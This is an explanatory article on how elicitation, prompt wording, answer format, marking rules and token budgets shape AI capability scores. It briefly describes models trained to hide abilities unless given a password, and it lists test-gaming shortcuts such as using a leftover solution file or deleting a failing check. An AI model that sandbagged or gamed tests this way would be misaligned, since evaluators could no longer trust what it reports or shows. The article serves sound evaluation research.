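# How elicitation and item difficulty determine measured capability in AI evaluations

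## What an evaluation score is made of

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence system can do. An evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, marks the answers by a fixed rule and reports a summary, usually the percentage right. Most models tested today are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text a fragment at a time. The tests range from school arithmetic to repairing real software. A benchmark is a published set of test questions that anyone can run. Companies consult the scores before they release a model, and public claims about what AI can or cannot do are often based on little else. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions.

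A model's score holds only for the questions in the test and the way the evaluator ran it, just as a boiling point holds only at a stated pressure. Changing either the questions or the method can change the score substantially, yet people tend to quote it as though it depended on the model alone.

### From a question to a number

An *item* in an evaluation is a question together with a rule for deciding whether an answer succeeds. In an invented example, the question is "Pens come in packs of three for £2, and Amira has £15. How many pens can she buy?" The answer is 21, because seven packs cost £14 and the remaining £1 is not enough for another.

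The evaluator wraps the item in a prompt, the text that the model reads. This prompt might be a request for a number only, or it might include a few solved examples and a request for the working, with the answer on the last line. The evaluator also sets how much the model may write, whether it may use a calculator, and the temperature, a parameter that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Carro and colleagues treat all of this as separate from the model itself and call it the model's operational context, in which they also include the computing hardware and the route of access.

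Then the model produces an output. Because of the element of chance, the same prompt may yield 21 on one run and 22 on the next. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches users' requests, according to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). (NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, among them the United States, Japan and the European Union.)

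The marking rule turns the output into a 1 or a 0. If a program does the marking, it may look for "21" at the end of the text, so a model that correctly answers "twenty-one" scores 0. For essays and other open answers, evaluators often have a second language model mark the output against written criteria, and NAAIMES advises them to check its marks against human ones. Finally, the evaluator averages the ones and zeros over all the items.

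A short formula keeps these parts separate. Let p(M, C, i) be the probability that model M succeeds at item i under conditions C. For a set I of n items, the score is

S(M, C, I) = [p(M, C, 1) + p(M, C, 2) + … + p(M, C, n)] / n

or, in words, the mean over the items of the probability of success under those conditions. A real run yields successes and failures, so the published percentage is an estimate of S. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the observed result on each item as the sum of a mean, which corresponds to p here, and a random error that averages zero. Running each item many times shrinks the error. It does nothing about a prompt that the model handles badly, because the damage from a bad prompt sits in p.

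The average doesn't show how successes are distributed across items. S is 50% both for a model that always solves half of the items and never solves the rest, and for a model that solves every item half of the time. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a real example of equal averages with different distributions. A group of LLMs averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions.

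NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A reader may take the average to mean either one. The second estimate is less certain because it has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

### What reports leave out

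Public statements usually name only the first of the three arguments in S(M, C, I), perhaps with the title of a benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports reduce an evaluation to a model, a benchmark name and a score. The paper gathers results from leaderboards, developers and independent testers. Its records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The missing setting was most often the limit on output length or the temperature. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where more than one organisation reported the same metric, the figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Readers can seldom notice such disagreements, because only one party had reported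 any results for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark.

Academic papers disclose little more about their settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 18,574 papers that test LLMs in medicine, law, education and other fields. Of the 3,052 papers for which they could obtain the full text and work out which settings applied, 36 (1.18%) disclosed all of those settings. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out extended working before it answers. Only 21.2% of the full texts on such models stated whether it was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the specific models tested.

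### One model, four scores

*Elicitation* is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, including prompt wording, thinking time, repeated attempts, tools and further training (fine-tuning). The settings used to produce a score are its *evaluation conditions*, the C in the formula. They may include a *scaffold*, or harness, which is a program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. Researchers measure *item difficulty* by how long a human needs to complete the item, by how often people or models fail it, or by features of the task, sometimes using a family of statistical models called item response theory.

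Now suppose an evaluator tests one model twice. Under bare conditions the model must reply at once with a number, in a single attempt and without tools. Under supported conditions it may write out its working and run short programs, and a scaffold passes the results back to it. The evaluator has two sets of items: easy ones like the question about pens, and hard ones that ask for the shortest possible timetable under ten interlocking constraints. The invented results look like this:

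| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conditions | 80% | 10% |
| Supported conditions | 94% | 55% |

Every score in the table comes from the same model. Its developer could advertise 94% and a critic could publish 10%, and both figures would be correct. Differences in support can also distort comparisons between models. A rival that scored 85% on the easy items with support would look better than this model at 80%, even though this model scores 94% with the same support.

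The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under given conditions and its score under the best conditions known. If the supported conditions are the best known, the gap here is 14 percentage points on the easy items and 45 on the hard ones. Real gaps can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that elicitation improves performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Small losses also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test setup each independently preserve 90% of a model's full performance, 39% is left. They acknowledge that independence is a simplification, since extra thinking time can partly make up for a missing scaffold. They also tried to use real numbers for SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software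 repairs, and the score fell from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. That result is only an illustration, because six of the steps are estimates and the three based on measurements also switch to an older model.

The items used to measure a capability have to match the claim being made about it. If the claim is about timetables, the scores in the left-hand column are irrelevant. The highest of the four scores, 94%, can't simply be taken as the capability. It is high partly because the items are easy, and anyone can raise a score by choosing easier items.

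The case for taking the maximum is stronger when it is taken across conditions. "Can" ordinarily means "can, given a fair chance", and a model that must answer a timetabling problem instantly doesn't get much of a chance. People who assess dangers have a further reason to use the highest score, because a malicious user will not stick to the bare prompt. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accordingly defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores models will achieve. But an evaluator knows only the conditions someone has tried. The 55% in the table is the best score so far, and a better scaffold may later raise it to 70%.

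A hospital or law firm may only need to know how a model will perform in the product its staff will use, with that product's prompt and tools, rather than the model's maximum performance. NAAIMES allows for this by defining elicitation as bringing out abilities at the level the evaluation's purpose requires, which need not be the upper limit. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety benchmark scores from direct use of a model did not carry over to use inside a scaffold. It goes further than NAAIMES and recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold as a single system, though the resulting score can't show how much of the success is due to the model.

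The table holds four measurements of *performance*, meaning what the model did under particular conditions. *Capability* is what the model is able to do, and evaluators have to infer it from performance. The invented data support the statement that this model solves about 55% of timetabling problems of this kind when it has room for its working and can run code. Whether that amounts to being able to solve them depends partly on what "able" means.

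### What a failure proves, and what a success proves

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capability, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with the false-belief test, which psychologists use to test whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. A child who understands this may still fail because she misunderstands the wording of the question. Likewise, an LLM that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the format the test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation than to the wrong one.

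Other failures occur because LLMs receive text in chunks called tokens, which makes questions about individual characters awkward for them. Such failures are little evidence about their reasoning. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether LLMs have minds, argues more generally that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability if something other than a lack of that capability explains the failure better.

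Researchers have also built models that fail tests of abilities they have. *The Elicitation Game* describes language models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password, so anyone who infers inability from a failure without the password will be wrong. Ordinary models also have abilities that tests miss, though nobody hid them on purpose, and evaluators have sometimes elicited such abilities long after a model's release.

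How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on how often a model with the ability would also fail. Suppose that with little elicitation, a capable model would fail a certain item 50% of the time and an incapable model 98% of the time. A failure is then about twice as likely from the incapable model, which is weak evidence. If better elicitation reduced the capable model's failure rate to 5% and left the incapable model's unchanged, a failure would be nearly twenty times as likely from the incapable model. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of inability when the evaluator has made a serious effort to prevent it.

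Successes need the same treatment. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If a capable model is right 90% of the time, one correct answer favours ability over guessing by 3.6 to one, and ten in a row on independent questions favour it by more than 350,000 to one. Ten correct answers therefore make luck an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have used a shortcut or memorised the answers. NAAIMES lists several shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online, finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment, or deleting the check that a faulty program was failing. A model that met the questions and answers during training would also get ten out of ten, or a hundred out of a hundred. A few new questions that the evaluator has kept private are better evidence against memorisation than any number of questions the model may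 have seen.

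## How the wording of prompts and the answer format change the score

Benchmarks store their questions as data, and an evaluator's software turns each question into an input for the model using a *prompt template*, a fixed wording with gaps for the question and any answer options. Mathematically, a template is a function T that maps a question q to an input T(q). The table shows the inputs that three templates produce from one invented question.

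| Template | Input |
|---|---|
| Open question | Which planet has the shortest year? Answer in one word. |
| Lettered options | Which planet has the shortest year? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. Reply with the letter only. |
| Solved example, numbered options | Which gas do plants take in to make sugar? 1. Oxygen 2. Helium 3. Carbon dioxide 4. Neon. Plants build sugar from carbon dioxide and water. Answer: 3. Which planet has the shortest year? 1. Venus 2. Mercury 3. Mars 4. Earth. Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a number. |

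The correct outputs are "Mercury", "B", and some working that ends in "Answer: 2", so a new template usually requires a new marking rule as well. If M(T(q)) is the model's output and g is the rule that compares it with the correct answer a, the probability of success on the item is

p = Pr[g(M(T(q)), a) = 1]

A poor prompt template, a model's lack of knowledge and a faulty marking rule all lower p, so you can't tell from a low score alone which of them caused it.

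A better prompt can raise p by clarifying what the evaluator wants, supplying information, or removing a *side demand*, which is a difficulty in the test unrelated to the ability the evaluator is trying to measure. Strict output format rules are a common side demand.

### Instructions, examples and working

Evaluators use instructions such as "Reply with the letter only" to tell the model what they want, but models don't always depend on them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2022 finding by Webson and Pavlick that models could still perform well with nonsensical instructions. Those models probably relied on statistical patterns in the rest of the prompt.

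Evaluators often put general instructions in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's message. The system prompt may also give the model a role, such as an expert in the subject, but roles don't seem to add much. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For models without built-in reasoning, asking the model to think step by step raised accuracy by 4.41 percentage points over a direct question, and asking it to do so as a reliability engineer raised accuracy by 4.25. A restrictive system prompt can also stop a scaffold from working, as happened in all ten cases tried with GPT-5.2 in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

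Few-shot prompting means putting solved examples in the prompt. It suited the language models of around 2020, which had learned to continue text but had little training in following instructions. The examples show the model the task and the form of the answer, and they may also supply a method. Results depended on details that a human test-taker would hardly notice. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) lists early studies in which predictions changed with the selection of examples, their order and the answer labels.

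In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that models did much better on arithmetic word problems when the examples in the prompt included the intermediate steps, a method they called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks without any examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the gain was often smaller than from a hand-written prompt and that the method worked only in models above a certain size. The sentence contains no information about the problem, so the models can't have learned arithmetic from it. Instead, they no longer have to produce the answer in one go, because each step they write becomes part of the text from which they produce the next. This fits a later meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that step-by-step prompts help mainly on mathematical and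 symbolic tasks, where there are intermediate results to write down.

Around the same time, researchers found that changes with no bearing on the task could move scores a long way. Sclar and colleagues varied such things as spacing, separators and capital letters in few-shot prompts. As *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recounts, they found open models highly sensitive to formatting and argued that results from a single format can misrepresent a model. Another early study, which *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites, reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and saw accuracy swing by between 13% and 75% across a set of benchmarks. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers was enough to reverse the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, according to Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*

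### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions include the correct answer among the options, so a model can recognise it, eliminate the others, or guess. In a study by Myrzakhan and colleagues, accuracy fell by about 25 points on average when models had to produce answers instead of choosing them. But the wrong options may also mislead a model, so it's hard to predict which format will give the higher score.

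Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* lets readers compare the effect of the answer format with that of a scaffold. The main experiment tested six models on four safety benchmarks in four configurations: direct questions and three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 runs, after exclusions such as empty responses and runs with the wrong model or prompt. A scaffold called ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. So did a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's answer. Both effects were within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating configurations as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

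The format results come from a separate experiment of 4,400 runs, in which five models answered 220 items as both multiple-choice and open questions. The figures are percentages of safe or correct answers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's stated opinion | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
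| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 85.4 | 76.2 |

On a fifth set, of only ten factual items, the formats gave nearly equal scores. The options may help a model recognise an answer it can't recall, which would explain the pattern on MMLU. But part of the gap arose because three of the fifty MMLU items referred to their options and made little sense without them. Leaving these out reduced the gap under direct questioning from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The multiple-choice version of the sycophancy questions explicitly lists the option that agrees with the user, which may explain the lower scores there.

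The format also changed which model scored highest. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. With open answers, Opus led with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

In this smaller experiment, Gringras also tried a scaffold that showed the whole question to every call. It made almost no difference. In multiple choice, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it, and in open form they gave 837 versus 843. The large loss under map-reduce came partly from a change in format. When that scaffold split up a question, it usually dropped the answer options, so most of the separate calls were answering an open question. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

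The format mattered more than most of the scaffolding here, but this finding has two limits. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open ones, so the gaps in the table combine the effects of format and marking. The questions also need no outside help, unlike those in GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy on those tasks by as much as 28 points.

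An evaluator can also do without a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the option letters. For the question about planets, the model's normalised probability for the right answer is

P(B) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

When a question is scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, the model can no longer fail by writing a sentence where the marking rule expects a letter. The probabilities also show how close the model came to choosing the right answer. But if the template leads the model towards a full sentence, all four letters may be very unlikely continuations, and their ranking may reveal little about what the model would have written.

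Reading the probabilities of the answer letters doesn't work for every model. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that some providers don't release these probabilities. Some reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the answer letter isn't the next token. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from one leaderboard that uses probabilities and another that records right and wrong answers, the models' estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two.

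### Correct answers marked wrong

Gringras describes a marking error that could easily have been mistaken for a real finding. To compare commercial agent frameworks on a two-option factual test, Gringras used a program that took a standalone capital letter in each output as the answer. One framework usually produced a single letter, while another produced answers averaging 765 characters, many of which began with phrases like "I can determine that". The program took the pronoun "I" as the chosen option and marked the answer wrong, which put the frameworks 48 points apart. When Gringras restricted the search to valid option letters, the gap fell to 15 points.

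A second fault in the same comparison was that the software left the answer options out of the bias test's prompt, so every model appeared never to choose "unknown". Gringras found both faults by reading the raw inputs and outputs. A statistical check that repeated the analysis under hundreds of different assumptions had not detected the pronoun error.

This kind of error especially affects verbose models. Llama 4 often discusses several options before it settles on one, so a program that takes the first option letter it finds will pick one up from the discussion. Taking the last letter instead, on the same responses, raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% in one test condition.

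If marking rules fail more often under some prompt templates than others, they will make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Hua and colleagues tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, they first scored Gemma-2 by the probabilities it gave the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level of chance, to 90%, depending on the template. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and another language model marked them, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation across templates of only half a percentage point.

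Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their multiple-choice comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking, because it also replaces option probabilities with written answers. Their comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, isolates it better, because both methods marked written answers. There, marking by a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as marking by a language model.

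Changing the template can also change which questions a model solves, even when its average score stays about the same. Human markers checked the answers to 300 questions from the six benchmarks under all twelve templates. The result was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Gains and losses on the other questions roughly cancelled out.

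### Sensitivity in reasoning models

Some of the early sensitivity to prompt wording came from how the models were evaluated. When Hua and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, the standard deviation of its scores across prompt templates fell from 14 points to 2. Reasoning models should vary even less, since they write out their working without being prompted to.

Preet and colleagues found that five step-by-step prompting techniques raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points in models without built-in reasoning, with no significant differences among the five. In four open models with reasoning switched on, no technique changed accuracy by more than 0.51 points.

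Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One prompt contained only the question, one assigned an expert role and a method, and one required a single-letter answer. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. Requiring a single letter did not significantly lower accuracy because the models did their reasoning before the visible answer began.

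The strongest models in Ku's test scored 97% to 99%, so a better prompt could add little. Two small models scored about 57% and 63% and could have improved much more, but their accuracy changed by less than two points across prompts. One of them had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a shorter test of 77 questions, where its score ranged from 53.2% to 70.1%, but the effect disappeared on the larger set. Some other reports of prompt sensitivity may also be chance results from short tests.

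Prompts that helped older models can lower the scores of newer ones. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that solved examples from a benchmark's own data significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models, while a plain request to think step by step added very little. According to the paper, the examples distract the model by making it imitate their style and format. Evaluators who still use few-shot prompting by default may therefore underestimate these models and overestimate new methods they compare with that baseline.

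Measuring the benefit of step-by-step prompts has also become harder, because it requires a baseline score from answers given without written reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons left the model free to reason in writing in the condition meant to produce direct answers. Many models do so unasked, and 29 open models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models in the study, a commercial model with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from a step-by-step prompt when the baseline merely requested a direct answer, but 16.0 points when the baseline forced one. Switching baselines also reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five.

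Preet and colleagues measured gains of about four points from letting models write out their working. In their direct prompt, they asked for only a letter, but the output limit left room for thousands of tokens. If some models used that room for working, the true benefit of working is larger than four points.

Typos and stray characters still lower models' scores. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, surrounding punctuation, irrelevant additions and paraphrases, while checking that the questions remained answerable. They took the most damaging change in each of four groups and averaged the results over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points on average across the groups, and GPT-5 lost 5.1. Changes to individual words, such as typos, lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points. A typical change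 would do less damage, since these figures reflect the worst change in each group. GPT-5 was also running with minimal thinking, so its results may be a poor guide to its performance with full reasoning. With step-by-step prompting, Opus's average loss under the worst word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the items. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which a model solves item i. The variance of its results, counted as ones and zeros, then splits into two parts:

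total variance = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The second part is zero if the wording never matters, because every pᵢ is then 0 or 1. If a model solves every item under half of the wordings, wording accounts for all of the variance. It accounted for roughly half in most of the open models Romanou and colleagues tested, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each input ran only once, so ordinary randomness is counted as an effect of wording.

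The choice between sensible prompts therefore now changes a reasoning model's score by only a point or two when its reasoning is switched on, at least on multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models in these comparisons date from 2025, and there is no obvious reason for later ones to be more sensitive. Noisy text, answer format and marking still affect scores. An evaluator now has more to gain from checking the marking program than from polishing the instructions, although searching through many prompts for the best one can still raise the score somewhat.

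### Side demands that hide an ability

Developmental psychologists have long argued over tests such as the false-belief test, which a child may fail only because of its wording. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines the same problem in language models and distinguishes side demands, which it calls auxiliary task demands, from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes the side demands even if the arithmetic stays the same.

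The experiments measured each ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other. To test grammar, the demanding method showed a model two sentences and asked which was more correct. The simpler method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, so there was no question to interpret. A similar pair of tests measured how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, the demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the simpler one only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives.

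Hu and Frank ran these tests on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction, they measured the difference between methods in log probabilities. For the other abilities, they used log odds, which convert an accuracy of p to log[p / (1 − p)]. The simpler methods generally worked better, and their advantage tended to be larger in smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, but not for the trick questions.

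Guessing may explain part of the result. A model with no ability will rank the right answer above one alternative about half the time but will almost never write it by luck, so small models could show a large gap between choosing and writing even if they had no hidden ability. This problem doesn't apply to the grammar test, where guessing gives 50% under both methods. The gap still narrowed with size there, though the statistical evidence was weaker (p = 0.046). The evidence from word prediction is stronger (p = 0.005), and guessing doesn't affect it because the measure is the probability of the correct word.

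All 13 were base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the gaps are probably larger than in a current commercial system. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model, OLMo 7B, saved at successive points in its training. Performance rose earlier in training under the simpler methods than under the demanding ones. When an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on how much else the test requires.

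## How thinking time and repeated attempts change the score

After choosing a prompt, an evaluator has to decide how much computation the model may use on each item, usually measured by the number of tokens it reads and writes. The model can use more tokens by working for longer, either writing out more reasoning or, if it is an agent that acts through tools, taking more steps. It can also start afresh several times. A budget of a million tokens allows one run of a million or ten runs of 100,000, and the two can produce quite different scores.

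### Combining several attempts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 50%, and gives various wrong answers in the remaining 20%. Its score on the question depends on how the evaluator combines the attempts.

| Method | Score | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 30% | A single attempt succeeds this often |
| pass@10 | 97% | Ten attempts will probably include a correct one |
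| Majority vote over many attempts | Near 0% | The model's most common answer is right (here it is wrong) |
| Best of ten, chosen by a perfect checker | 97% | The model and the checker together deliver a correct answer |

Average success is a suitable measure for a user who will ask once and act on the reply. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could recognise the correct attempt. Voting needs no checker, but if a model's most common answer is wrong, voting makes that answer more likely to be selected. If the checker couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, the last score in the table would fall back to 30%.

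METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, cites two results that show how much an automatic checker matters when a model gets many attempts. AlphaCode, a program-writing system, went from solving almost no problems on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. But without an automatic checker, majority voting and models trained to score answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

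If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 5% gives 64% over 20 attempts, since 0.95^20 is about 0.36. Evaluators don't know p, so they run n attempts, count c successes and estimate pass@k from those. The standard estimate, which Yang (2026) uses in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and k is no larger than n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With one success in 20 attempts, the estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 19/20 = 0.05. For k = 10 it is 0.50, because half of all groups of ten include the one success. The same record can therefore appear as 5% or 50%. It is also thin evidence for either figure, since one success in 20 is compatible with true rates from about 0.1% to 25%.

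A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its items, and it can differ between models with the same average success rate. Of the two 50% models described earlier, the one that always solves the same half of the items stays at 50% for every k, while the one that solves every item half of the time reaches 99.9% at k = 10. Repeated attempts also raise the score of a model that guesses. Picking at random on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%, so pass@k is only useful where a lucky answer is unlikely.

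### When every attempt fails

A run of failures limits how high the success rate can be, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If a model fails all of 128 attempts, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^128 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/128 ≈ 2.3%

The 3/n shortcut is known as the rule of three. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on what an attempt costs and whether anyone can check the result. At $10 an attempt, each success would cost $1,000 on average.

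The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If every run stopped at a token limit before the model could finish, another thousand runs with the same limit would reveal little about what the model could do with a higher one.

### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, could submit up to 999 answers in a run. When a run's history grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the enlarged one. Its last two columns compare using the enlarged budget for one long run with splitting it across ten shorter runs, at least one of which has to succeed.

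| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
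| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The FrontierMath figures come from only twelve problems. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the last two columns count a run as a success if its score reached the median.

Splitting the token budget into ten shorter runs helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers from its own knowledge without tools. On the other three benchmarks, splitting helped only near the largest budgets tested, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. The newest models gained less from separate runs, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run.

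McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, which raises these scores and makes even the score for one long run resemble pass@k. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who doesn't already know the answer to an expert question can't give a model such feedback, although a programmer with a good set of tests can.

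Cybersecurity tasks offer the clearest evidence that common budgets are too small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models released from November 2025 onward benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a separate test on simulated networks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

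The token budget has a large effect on a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the horizon for 80% success on cyber tasks at about 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also makes progress over the past year look about 60% steeper, because newer models benefit more from the extra tokens. AISI still kept the 2.5-million cap in some of its published estimates because, without it, the models succeeded so often that the tasks were too easy to yield a time horizon.

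Results on software tasks look different. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, using the Claude Code scaffold, the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed. This agrees with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro in the table. But AISI reports that software scores rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The findings are compatible if most of the benefit comes in the first several million tokens, which the usual budgets already cover.

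The length of the tasks may explain much of the difference. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. If the trend continues, a week-long task would take billions. As agents use more tokens, scores on a benchmark of short tasks should therefore level off early, while scores on one of long tasks should keep rising. Tasks varied a lot around the trend, and human time is only a rough guide to difficulty.

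MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests models on long software tasks in which they must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. The Decoder reports that a single run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, whereas many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually plateaus. The cyber results fit the claim about diminishing returns but don't yet show a plateau. If every doubling adds the same number of points, going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds no more than going from 1 million to 2 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.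 Cost per success starts high because short runs rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

Most of these curves come from long runs. The evaluator notes when each run succeeded and counts it as a failure at any smaller budget. METR points out that this matches testing each budget separately only if the agent works the same way whatever its budget. An agent that knew it had little time might take a quicker route, in which case the curves understate what it can do on a small budget and overstate the benefit of a large one.

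### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

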